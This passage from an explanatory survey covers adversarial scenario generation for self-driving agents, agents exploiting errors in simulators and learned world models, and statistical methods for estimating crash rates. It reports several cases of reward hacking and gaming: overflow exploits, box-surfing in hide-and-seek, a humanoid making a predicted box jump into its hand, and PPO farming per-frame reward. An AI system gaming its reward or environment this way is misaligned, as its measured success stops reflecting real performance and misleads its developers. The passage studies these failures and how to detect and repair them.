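Adversarial training may also help because 382 recordings are few enough to overfit to, and attacks add variety. If so, a larger collection of ordinary recordings could provide part of the same benefit. The temperature experiment with ADV-0 is partial evidence that targeted attacks help beyond adding variety, because nearly random variation worked less well. A direct test would compare an agent trained on these attacks with one trained on many thousands of extra recordings.

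### Attackers that drive like nobody

Even a solvable attack is useless if no real driver would behave that way. Nie and colleagues describe generated cars that spin on the spot or make physically impossible turns to hit the agent. An agent that trains against them may prepare for dangers it will never meet and be less prepared for common ones.

SAGE treats the road layout as a strict condition. In its training pairs, any path that respects the map beats any path that does not, such as one that leaves the road. Among the valid paths, the winner has the higher score

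$$R(y) = w_{\text{adv}}\, R_{\text{adv}}(y) - w_{\text{real}}\, P_{\text{real}}(y)$$

where $R_{\text{adv}}$ measures the threat to the agent and $P_{\text{real}}$ is a penalty for unnatural driving. The researchers train one generator that favours danger and another that favours realism. They then average the weights of the two networks:

$$\psi(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\psi_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\psi_{\text{adv}}$$

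By changing λ, a developer can make the traffic more or less aggressive without further training.

At its most aggressive setting, SAGE caused trained agents to crash in almost as many scenarios as CAT did (28.4% against 30.3%), with a much lower penalty for unnatural behaviour (1.5 against 8.2). But SAGE was trained on a realism penalty and CAT was not, and SAGE was no closer overall to recorded traffic in acceleration, speed and turning. Nie and colleagues suggest that SAGE finds rare but coherent behaviour. The results are equally compatible with behaviour that is unnatural in ways the penalty does not capture.

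Real crashes offer a more independent standard. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with roughly 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents and excluded unclear recordings and unavoidable collisions, which left about 144 scenarios with the paths of 385 road users. It labelled each road user's behaviour as safe, neutral or unsafe, depending on whether that behaviour had made the accident more or less serious.

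A system called RCG chooses the attack that most resembles unsafe behaviour in real accidents. It does this with a network that the researchers first trained to group similar behaviour in a large set of ordinary recordings, then refined with the crash data. A motion-prediction model still generates the possible attacks, so the crash data affect only the choice among them.

When this selection rule was added to CAT and to SEAL, another attack generator, agents trained with it had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven test settings. The crash data are few, and they are imprecise because software estimated the paths from video. But they contain behaviour that recordings of ordinary traffic almost entirely lack, such as a driver who swerves to avoid one car and endangers another.

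### Meeting a new attacker

A policy can also do well against the attacker it trained with and badly against others. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The runner had learned by playing against other trained agents. The researchers froze its policy and trained a new blocker against it, with less than 3% as much experience as the runner had.

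The new blocker never stood up and collapsed into odd positions on the ground, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time. The blocker hardly ever obstructed the runner physically, so it had evidently won by presenting the runner with unfamiliar observations.

The researchers then retrained the runner against this blocker, and it learned to win. But when they froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack, they found another blocker that beat it, so retraining had not made the runner robust in general.

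The driving studies use a milder test, in which the agent faces attackers that were not designed to beat it after training. Nie and colleagues tested four kinds of agents against three attackers. The table shows the agents' collision rates.

| Trained with | SAGE attacks | CAT attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| CAT | 37% | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based attacker | 33% | 34.8% | 29.3% |
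| Recorded traffic only | 44% | 45.4% | 46.1% |

For each attacker, the agents that had trained with it crashed least. Several of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was typically two to five points, but overfitting to an attacker would produce this pattern.

Much of the benefit still carried over to attacks the agents had not trained against. Under rule-based attacks, training with the rule-based attacker lowered the collision rate by 16.8 points compared with training on recorded traffic alone. Training with CAT lowered it by 7.2 points, about 43% as much. Under CAT's attacks, agents trained with the rule-based attacker got 68% of the gain from training with CAT, although some of that may be due to their slow driving.

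ADV-0's developers made a larger comparison, averaging over six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five runs each. These are the crash rates, with "heuristic" for a simple hand-designed attacker:

| Trained with | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Heuristic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| ADV-0, generator not trained | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% |
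| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| Heuristic attacker | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |

In this table, agents showed no visible advantage against an attacker they had trained with. Agents trained with the heuristic attacker did worse against it than CAT's agents did, and ADV-0's agents did best against every attacker. Training the generator lowered crash rates by 0.7 to 2.8 points. This gain was consistent but modest compared with the variation between runs, which was two to four points.

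The two tables therefore differ on how much agents overfit to an attacker, although both experiments used MetaDrive and Waymo recordings. The second table averages over more algorithms, so it is less likely to reflect the quirks of any one. Largely the same research groups in Shanghai and Hong Kong developed AlignADV, ADV-0 and SAGE, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Both tables report easier tests than the one with the humanoids. CAT and SAGE start from the same kind of motion-prediction model, and ADV-0 also tunes a model trained on ordinary traffic. All of these attackers change one car's path in a short recording. An agent could do well in every column of the table and still be vulnerable to something these models rarely propose, such as two cars closing in together. To look for such a weakness, researchers would have to freeze the finished agent and train a new attacker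 against it, preferably one with a different design.

ADV-0 also tested agents on dangerous moments found in the recordings, with no designed attacker. When the other cars could react, ADV-0's agents had near misses in 63% of these scenarios, CAT's in 83%, and agents trained on recorded traffic in 90%. This is better evidence against overfitting to an attacker than either table. However, a near miss here means getting close without a collision, so the rate would also fall if some near misses turned into crashes. The average minimum time to collision was also best for ADV-0's agents, at 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.83 for CAT's and 0.59 for those trained on recorded traffic.

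### Practising among copies instead

Some researchers train driving policies without designing an attacker. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy entirely by self-play, in which each copy drives toward its own destination and none is rewarded for causing a crash. Dangerous situations arise when many vehicles need the same piece of road.

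The researchers varied the vehicles and the reward weights, so that some copies drove more aggressively than others. This made the traffic less uniform than it would be with identical drivers.

The GIGAFLOW simulator produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics cards. The policy trained in it drove 1.6 billion kilometres during training, enough to meet many dangerous situations that nobody designed. The million steps in AlignADV's experiments, at ten per second, amount to about 28 hours of driving. In that time, an agent would hardly ever meet a dangerous situation unless someone designed it.

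The policy, trained without any human driving data, also achieved the best results at the time on three outside benchmarks, including one with recorded human traffic. In GIGAFLOW itself, it drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents.

The benchmark results are better evidence than the figure of 17.5 years, because the benchmark traffic was not made up of copies of the policy. The 17.5-year figure comes from the simulator in which the policy learned. The policies in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* did much worse among rule-based cars than among copies of themselves, so a long interval between incidents in familiar traffic is weak evidence that a policy can handle unfamiliar drivers.

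Policies trained by self-play can still be vulnerable to a deliberate attacker. The humanoid runners had learned by self-play too, and they lost to an opponent that would have been useless against most other players. Driving policies may be less vulnerable, since a car's movements are much more limited than a humanoid's and real drivers rarely try to cause a crash. But the benchmarks do not train an attacker against the finished policy, so they do not test whether one would succeed.

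Self-play and adversarial training could also be combined. Self-play could provide broad experience with little computation, and an attacker trained against the resulting policy could search for situations that self-play missed. The experiments with CAT, ADV-0 and AlignADV all compare adversarial training with training on a few hundred replayed recordings, which is a weak alternative. A more informative experiment would give adversarial training and self-play the same amount of computation, then test both policies against a newly trained attacker.

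## When the agent exploits errors in the simulator

A policy that handles new scenes and new attackers can still depend on errors in the simulator that runs them all. Researchers call it *model exploitation* when an agent gains reward from a simulator error in a way that would not succeed in reality.

### Exploits in physics engines

A physics engine computes motion and contact from hand-written equations, with simplifications and sometimes bugs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples of algorithms exploiting bugs. In one, an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best of many candidate solutions, had to brake landing aircraft with as little force as possible. It found solutions whose force was too large for the program to store. The number overflowed and the program recorded a force of zero, so solutions that would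 have been disastrous on a real aircraft got almost perfect scores.

Agents trained with reinforcement learning can also learn to exploit errors in the simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding a box, even when it was not on the ground.

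Selecting the policy with the highest simulated score is enough to exploit the simulator's errors, even without a deliberate search for them. Suppose 100 policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator's errors shift each one's estimated success rate at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 12.5 points on average. With 10,000 policies, the figure rises to about 19 points, so a longer search makes the problem worse. Reinforcement learning finds high simulated scores more efficiently than random search, because it moves towards whatever has earned reward so far.

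Programmers can correct a bug in a physics engine once they notice it. Domain randomization also helps if the exploit works only at a particular friction or mass, but not if the error is present at every setting.

### Training inside a world model

A world model has no equations for a programmer to correct. It learns from recordings instead, and in robotics it usually predicts video. Training a policy inside one typically goes as follows:

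1. Researchers record a robot's camera images and actions, including clumsy and failed attempts.
2. They train the world model to predict the next frames from recent frames and the robot's actions.
3. They train a reward model, or an extra output of the world model, to judge success from the images.
4. Each imagined episode starts from one or more recorded frames.
5. The policy chooses actions, the world model predicts the resulting frames, and these become the input for the next actions and the next prediction.
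6. The reward model scores the episode, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy.

Practising inside a learned world model lets researchers get much more training from a limited number of real attempts. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave several methods the same 2,500 episodes in each of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. A policy that had seen one demonstration per task succeeded in 40.5% of attempts. Reinforcement learning directly on the 2,500 episodes raised this to 44.6%, while using them to train a world model and then practising inside it raised it to 69.5%.

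The weak point is step 5, because an error in one predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next. If each prediction independently had a 98% chance of being essentially right, all 10 predictions in a sequence would be right 82% of the time, and all 15 in a longer one 74% of the time. Real models may do worse, because a wrong frame can show a situation unlike anything in the recordings.

As errors accumulated in WoVR's world model, a standard measure of visual difference from the true video rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. The model always receives the episode's first frame along with the most recent ones, which limits the drift. In a separate comparison on one group of tasks, removing that first frame raised the difference over 512 frames from 0.091 to 0.133.

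The world model's errors also grow as the policy learns. The model was trained on recordings of an earlier policy, and the improved policy takes actions that are rare or absent in those recordings. So the model is least reliable for the new behaviour that training is meant to produce.

### Genie 3 and SIMA 2

Genie 3, a world model Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a person or an agent can move around in. It generates 24 frames per second and keeps a world consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind acknowledged that agents have a limited range of actions in these worlds and that the model has difficulty simulating several independent agents in one place.

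SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is a DeepMind agent that follows instructions in video games and other virtual worlds. After learning from human play, it can practise without further demonstrations. A Gemini model proposes tasks and estimates how well the agent did, and the recorded attempts become training data for the next version. DeepMind also used this procedure in worlds generated by Genie 3. The world and the reward then both come from learned models, so an error in either could reinforce useless behaviour. Testing the agent in ordinary games, whose rules do not depend on Genie, would reveal some of that behaviour.

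In February 2026 the self-driving company Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a model from its sister company DeepMind. The simulator generates camera and lidar data for situations that Waymo's cars rarely record. Its errors are hardest to notice in these situations because there is little real data to compare the generated data with.

### The box that jumped into the hand

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They first trained a world model with 1.4 billion parameters on 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot handling objects without a fixed task. They then trained the policy from scratch in imagined episodes of 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds.

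The agent exploited the model's errors in at least two ways. In one, the robot moved its hand into the pose it would have when lifting, and the predicted box jumped into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. A plausible explanation for the first is that in the recordings, a hand in a lifting pose usually held a box, so the model learned to predict the box from the pose.

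To correct the world model, the researchers ran the policy that had exploited its errors on the real robot, where the box stayed on the table, and added recordings of these runs to the training data. They then retrained the world model and trained a policy in it again. They did this seven times, adding between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data per round and 4.4 hours in total. In the examples they show, the box no longer moves without contact in the repaired model.

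This is an efficient way to choose data because the policy exposes errors that matter for the reward. The researchers also had a person wear a virtual-reality headset and act inside the world model to look for places where it failed.

The final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts. The researchers do not report a success rate for the policies before the repair, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It was probably large, since a policy that relies on the box jumping into the hand in simulation cannot lift a real one.

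The same researchers also trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into position and a four-legged robot to push a cube into a goal. The table shows how many of ten real-world attempts succeeded.

| Training method | T-shaped block | Cube into goal | Humanoid and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| PPO in the same world model | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Their method with a smaller, less accurate world model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
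| Imitation of demonstrations | not tested | 6 (easier criterion) | 7 |

The third row is strong evidence that the world model's accuracy matters, because the policies trained in the smaller model failed all 30 attempts. In one imagined episode, that model repeatedly showed the cube in places where it was not. It was also overconfident. On the humanoid task, the spread among its predictions was 0.275 times their actual error, compared with 0.665 times for the large model. A developer who relied on disagreement among its predictions to find errors would therefore have missed many.

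PPO did badly in the same repaired world model, so an accurate model is not sufficient. The paper's own method uses the large model to supply the frames and the small one to estimate how a slight change in an action would change the reward. These estimates make learning much more efficient, so PPO may have done badly because it learned too little.

One of PPO's failures exploited a flaw in the reward rather than in the world model. On the cube task, the reward model gave 1 point for each frame that resembled part of a demonstration and 10 for reaching the goal. In short episodes, the PPO policy repeatedly approached the cube and backed away, collecting the single points. This would have earned points even in a perfect world model.

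### The policy that moved in front of the cube

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training in a world model, the robot sometimes moved in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. The paper calls this reward hacking and attributes it to the world model's failure to capture the exact positions of the gripper and the cube.

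Video models are particularly prone to such mistakes because most robot recordings show successes. When an arm narrowly misses an object, the model tends to show it succeeding. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their model on near misses as well as successes. On three sets of test videos, two from LIBERO and one from a real robot, the predicted outcome matched the true one in 92%, 90% and 90% of cases. Without near misses in the training data, the figures fell to 60%, 66% and 54%.

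To fix the remaining errors, the researchers ran the newly trained policy on the real robot, added its successes and near misses to the data, and retrained the world model. They then retrained the original policy from the beginning in the improved model. The table shows the number of successes in 30 real attempts at each task.

| Policy | Cup onto plate | Cube into dustpan |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4 (13.3%) | 8 (26.7%) |
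| Trained in the first world model | 11 (36.7%) | 12 (40.0%) |
| Trained in the retrained world model | 15 (50.0%) | 16 (53.3%) |

The policy that exploited the world model still outperformed the original, so exploitation can coexist with real progress. Across both tasks, success rose from 20% for the original policy to 38% for the exploiting policy and 52% after the repair. The total gain of 32 points is well outside its 95% margin of about 16. The 13 points gained after the repair are within their margin of about 18, so the repair's true effect may be smaller or larger. Both later policies started from the original, so the last gain did not come from training the exploiting policy for longer. But the second world model had both more data and more relevant data, and either could have helped.

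### When a model ranks two policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of the problem. Let $J_{\text{model}}$ be a policy's expected return in the world model and $J_{\text{real}}$ its expected return in reality. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) > J_{\text{model}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi') > J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

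In the humanoid's case, $\pi$ would be the policy that holds the hand in the lifting pose, and $\pi'$ would be a slower policy that actually grasps the handle. Under this definition, a model can be safe even if all its return estimates are wrong, as long as they rank the policies correctly.

The paper's main theorem shows that this almost never holds when there are many policies to choose from. A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each situation, and these can change by tiny amounts. At any policy, one direction of change raises the return in the model fastest, and one raises the real return fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, so the model ranks the policies before and after that change in the wrong order.

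This is avoided only if the two directions agree at every policy in the region. The paper proves that the model and reality must then rank all policies identically, including those outside the region. So if they rank any two policies differently, every region, however small, contains wrongly ordered pairs. The theorem excludes the trivial case in which all policies get the same return. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because wrongly ordered pairs exist among them too.

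The theorem does not imply that training will find a harmful pair. Most wrongly ordered pairs may differ by too little to notice. The proof also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, which a robot with a camera does not have. If a developer compares only, say, three finished policies, the model may well rank them correctly, although the paper found no simple condition that guarantees this.

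### How far ahead a policy can safely plan

The paper therefore also examines when *large* ranking errors are impossible. It calls a model ε-exploitable if there are two policies where the first scores more than ε higher than the second in the model but more than ε lower in reality.

For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step in which it holds a box. It can hold the box by the handle or by the edge. In reality, the handle grip never slips and the edge grip has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, after which the robot earns nothing more. The world model has these the wrong way round. With discount factor γ, the grip that never slips has an expected return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the grip that slips with probability δ has a return of

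$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that count towards the return.

| γ | Effective horizon | Return, reliable grip | Return, slipping grip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100.0 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

A policy trained in this model learns to hold the box by the edge. As a result, it loses 8% of the achievable return with the short horizon and half with the long one, even though the model's predictions for a single step are never off by more than one percentage point.

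For rewards between 0 and 1, this example is also the worst case. Let δ now be the largest error in the model's probabilities for a single step, over all situations and actions, and let $h$ be the effective horizon. No policy's return in the model can then differ from its real return by more than

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

If the model wrongly prefers $\pi$ by more than ε while reality prefers $\pi'$ by more than ε, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. They cannot exceed $2B$, so this is impossible when $B \leq \varepsilon$. Setting $B$ equal to ε and solving for $h$ gives the longest horizon at which this guarantee holds, which the paper calls the *safe horizon*:

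$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} + \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2}$$

With an error of 0.01 per step and a tolerance of 1 point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which is 10 steps here. Because of the square root, doubling the horizon at the same tolerance requires about a quarter of the error per step.

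The model must be very accurate at the settings robotics researchers use. Amigo and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99. To rule out ranking errors of more than 5 points out of 100, a model's error δ could be at most about 1 in 1,900 at any step. This limit applies to the worst situation and action, so good average accuracy is not enough. A video model that assigns all its probability to a slightly wrong frame has δ = 1, because it gives the true frame zero probability. The safe horizon is then $1+\varepsilon$ steps.

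So we cannot use the formula to certify a video model, but it does give us a reason to plan over shorter horizons when the model is poor. Lowering γ shortens the horizon, but it also makes the policy give too little weight to rewards that arrive late.

### Comparing the defences

WoVR leaves γ unchanged and shortens the stretch that the world model has to predict. It starts some episodes from recorded frames shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail, such as just before a grasp, so the model doesn't have to predict the whole approach first. WoVR also retrains the world model once, on episodes from the improved policy.

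HaWMPO, a system based on WoVR, tries to detect false predictions instead. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a network to give each group of eight predicted frames a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1. To make the training labels, they compared predictions with real recordings on depth, motion and visual features, and added a measure of image quality. The score then reduces the reward $R$:

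$$\hat{R} = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

They mostly set α to 0.3, so an imagined success with a score of 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1.

The table compares the average success of policies trained with and without each defence. All three comparisons used LIBERO, a physics simulator, in place of the real world.

| Defence | Groups of tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from frames near a likely failure (WoVR) | Spatial, Object | 79.7% | 82.5% |
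| Retraining on the new policy's episodes (WoVR) | Spatial, Object | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Reducing the reward for hallucinations (HaWMPO) | Spatial, Object, Goal | 60.9% | 63.7% |

Retraining has the largest measured effect, and the comparison behind it is good because both versions of the world model learned from 2,500 episodes. In one version, 1,000 of those episodes came from the improved policy. Using 2,500 episodes from the original policy instead of 1,500 had added only 1.7 points, so the content of the data mattered more than the amount.

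The success rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 attempts per group of tasks. If so, the 95% margin for each difference in the table is about 3.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. Of the three gains, only the 5-point gain from retraining exceeds this margin. The absolute success rates in the last row can't be compared with those above it, because Chen and colleagues trained for a fixed 200 steps and left out WoVR's retraining.

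HaWMPO's average also obscures differences between the three groups. The penalty raised success by 8.0 points on Spatial and 2.6 on Object but lowered it by 2.4 on Goal. With α set to 1, success on Goal was 2.2 points higher than without the penalty, but the researchers found this value by trying several on the same benchmark. On a real humanoid, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, WoVR without retraining in 29, and the original policy in 27. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

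People labelled 18 of 50 groups of predicted frames as hallucinated. Given a random hallucinated group and a random faithful one, the detector scored the hallucinated one higher 94% of the time. Using poor image quality alone to pick out the hallucinated group worked only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. In this small sample, the hallucinated frames tended to look better than the faithful ones, so a developer cannot rely on blurry images as a warning.

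A good detector may still have little effect because of how training uses the reward. HaWMPO uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy makes a group of eight attempts, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven attempts fail and the eighth succeeds only through a hallucination. Reducing its reward from 1 to 0.85 shrinks the average and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so its advantage stays at about 2.5. The penalty has an effect only when the group also contains a more believable success. Discarding attempts above a certain hallucination score would avoid this problem but would also discard useful attempts.

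The policy may also learn to produce hallucinations that the detector misses, since these keep their full reward. Chen and colleagues trained the detector once, before reinforcement learning, so it has the same problem with new behaviour as a world model that is never retrained. The defences could be combined by retraining both the detector and the world model on the new policy's episodes.

### Choosing what to practise in a world model

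In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) combined training in a world model with Prioritized Level Replay, which stores promising scenes and returns to them. They trained a world model on recordings from seven Procgen games and then left it unchanged. Half the time, the agent started from a random recorded state and practised for a random number of steps, which was meant to stop it from exploiting a fixed end to each episode. Otherwise, it returned to a stored starting state with a high score.

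The reported results on new levels are much better than those of earlier methods. The tests used the actual games, so an agent that had only learned to exploit the world model would have done badly.

However, the method's scoring carries a risk, because it favours starting states from which things go better than the agent expected. If a simulator error makes a box jump into the robot's hand, the result is much better than expected, so the program would send the agent back to that situation repeatedly. The score falls once the agent has learned to expect the jump, but by then it has learned the exploit. In a robot's world model, it would be sensible to check the highest-scoring situations against real recordings before training on them.

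### Why new scenes from the same model do not help

Held-out scenes from the same world model can still contain that model's errors. If a box jumps into the hand whenever the hand takes a certain pose, it will probably do so on a new table and in a new kitchen too, and the policy will succeed there by exploiting the same error.

Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the success rate in training scenes, $S_{\text{new}}$ the rate in held-out scenes from the same world model and $S_{\text{real}}$ the rate in comparable real scenes. The full loss from training to reality has two parts:

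$$S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{real}} = (S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{new}}) + (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{real}})$$

The drop in a policy's success rate from its training scenes to the real robot has two parts. The first is the generalization gap, which is the drop from training scenes to held-out generated scenes. The second is the drop from held-out scenes to the robot, which includes the effect of model exploitation and can't be measured by any test inside the world model. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time in training scenes, 88% in held-out scenes and 30% on the robot would have a generalization gap of only 2 points but lose another 58 points on the robot.

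WoVR's training curves show that before Jiang and colleagues retrained the world model, success inside it could keep rising while success in the LIBERO simulator lagged behind. A developer who saw only the success rate inside the world model would have thought the policy was still improving steadily. After the retraining, the two success rates agreed better. The same problem affects world models that developers use to evaluate finished policies.

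A second world model is a better test of the agent if its mistakes differ from the first model's. But if both models learned from the same recordings, and none of those recordings shows a robot closing its hand just beside a handle, both may predict a successful grasp when the agent does this.

Attempts on the real robot avoid this problem, and it doesn't take many to detect a large exploit. Nine successes in 30 attempts would put the true success rate between about 17% and 48%, far below the 88% in the example. The test has to use the newest policy, because each repair to the simulator removes the exploits that the previous policy found, and the next policy may find others. Amigo and colleagues went back to the real robot seven times.

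## Testing safety in generated scenes

A developer can test an agent to find out how it fails, or to estimate how often it will fail once people use it. Scenes for finding failures should contain as much danger as possible, while those for estimating the failure rate should contain each danger as often as it occurs in real use, unless the developer corrects the estimate for the difference.

Crash rates from a search for failures are a poor measure of an agent's safety because they depend heavily on the search. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested driving agents trained with three algorithms. On average, the agents crashed 82.0% of the time in scenarios from the researchers' own system, ScenGE, and 40.1% of the time in scenarios from an older generator. The agents were the same, so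 the difference comes from the generators, and neither figure estimates how often the agents would crash on real roads.

*SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) trains a network to produce settings, such as a camera angle or a type of weather, in which a trained agent does badly. Its "fooling rate" is the share of these settings in which the agent's score falls below a threshold. A high rate means that the network has learned where the agent is weak. This helps with diagnosis, because the network can produce a range of bad settings instead of a single example, but the rate doesn't measure how often the agent would meet them.

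### Searching for likely failures

A tester can make almost any car crash in a simulator by having an oncoming car swerve into its lane at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the failure that is most likely to happen. They treat everything outside the agent's control as a series of random *disturbances*, such as sensor errors, gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. The method searches for the most probable series that ends in a failure:

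$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation at that step, and $E$ is the set of failures.

A second agent, trained by reinforcement learning, does the searching. It chooses a disturbance at each step and receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

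$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure, for example the smallest distance between two aircraft. It lets the searcher distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run. The logarithms add up over the run, so a higher sum means a more likely path. Suppose one crash requires three small sensor errors, each with a probability of 5%, and another requires a single swerve with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The sums are −9.0 and −11.5, so the sensor errors, which are 12.5 times as likely, score higher.

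The method needs little access to the system under test. Many simulators don't expose their internal state, but if all their randomness comes from seeds, the searcher can choose seeds instead of disturbances and replay any run exactly. Lee and colleagues used this approach on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. A variant runs two systems side by side to find situations in which only one fails. This can reveal what an agent does worse after another round of training.

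*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars. Deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than the tree search that Lee and colleagues had used, and the failures it found were more likely to occur. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search often returns crashes the car could not have avoided and tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures.

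Even a perfect search for the most likely path to failure would not give the failure rate. An agent might have one path to failure with a probability of 1 in a million and 10,000 others with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. The search would return only the first path, although the others together are 1,000 times as likely.

### From staged dangers to a crash rate

To estimate a rate, a tester could simulate ordinary traffic and count crashes. Crashes are rare there, so nearly all the runs would be uneventful. *Importance sampling* makes the dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of a scenario and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate over $N$ runs is

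$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ ends in a crash}]\; \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 drives and stages a cut-in, in which another car moves sharply into the agent's lane, in 500 of them. The agent crashes in 20 of these 500 and in none of the others. In reality, cut-ins occur in 0.1% of drives. Each crash therefore has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and the estimated rate is 20 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00004, or 1 crash in 25,000 drives, provided nothing else causes crashes. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need about 500,000 drives to see 20 crashes.

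With only 20 crashes in 500 cut-ins, the crash rate is still quite uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 1 crash in 38,000 drives to 1 in 16,000, and this assumes that the real frequency of cut-ins is exactly 0.1%. If the frequency is 0.2%, the crash rate doubles.

The staged cut-ins also have to resemble real ones, or the weights have to account for the difference. Suppose all 20 crashes came from the 250 cut-ins with the shortest gaps, and such short gaps make up half of the staged cut-ins but only a tenth of real ones. The correct estimate is then 0.001 × 0.1 × 20/250, or 1 crash in 125,000 drives. Weighting all cut-ins equally would overstate the crash rate fivefold, and would understate it if the staged cut-ins were gentler than real ones.

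In traffic with many cars, it is difficult to choose which dangers to stage and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make this choice in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres when these would reveal the most about the vehicle under test. Most moments in ordinary driving are irrelevant to that choice and add noise to the training, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined the critical moments together, which is why they call the method "dense".

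Importance weights then convert the crashes into a crash rate for normal traffic. The researchers tested a real automated car on test tracks, with simulated cars added to what its software perceived. They report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary sampling. However, the weights depend on a statistical model of how people drive, and recordings contain the least data on rare and dangerous behaviour. Faster testing does not correct errors in that model, which limit the accuracy of the estimated crash rate.

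### What a clean record shows

Often an agent passes every test. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of passing $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the agent crashes less than once in 25,000 drives, the tester would need about 75,000 drives without a crash.

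Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation for real roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate for American drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To demonstrate a lower rate with 95% confidence, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, and the count would start again after every substantial change to the software.

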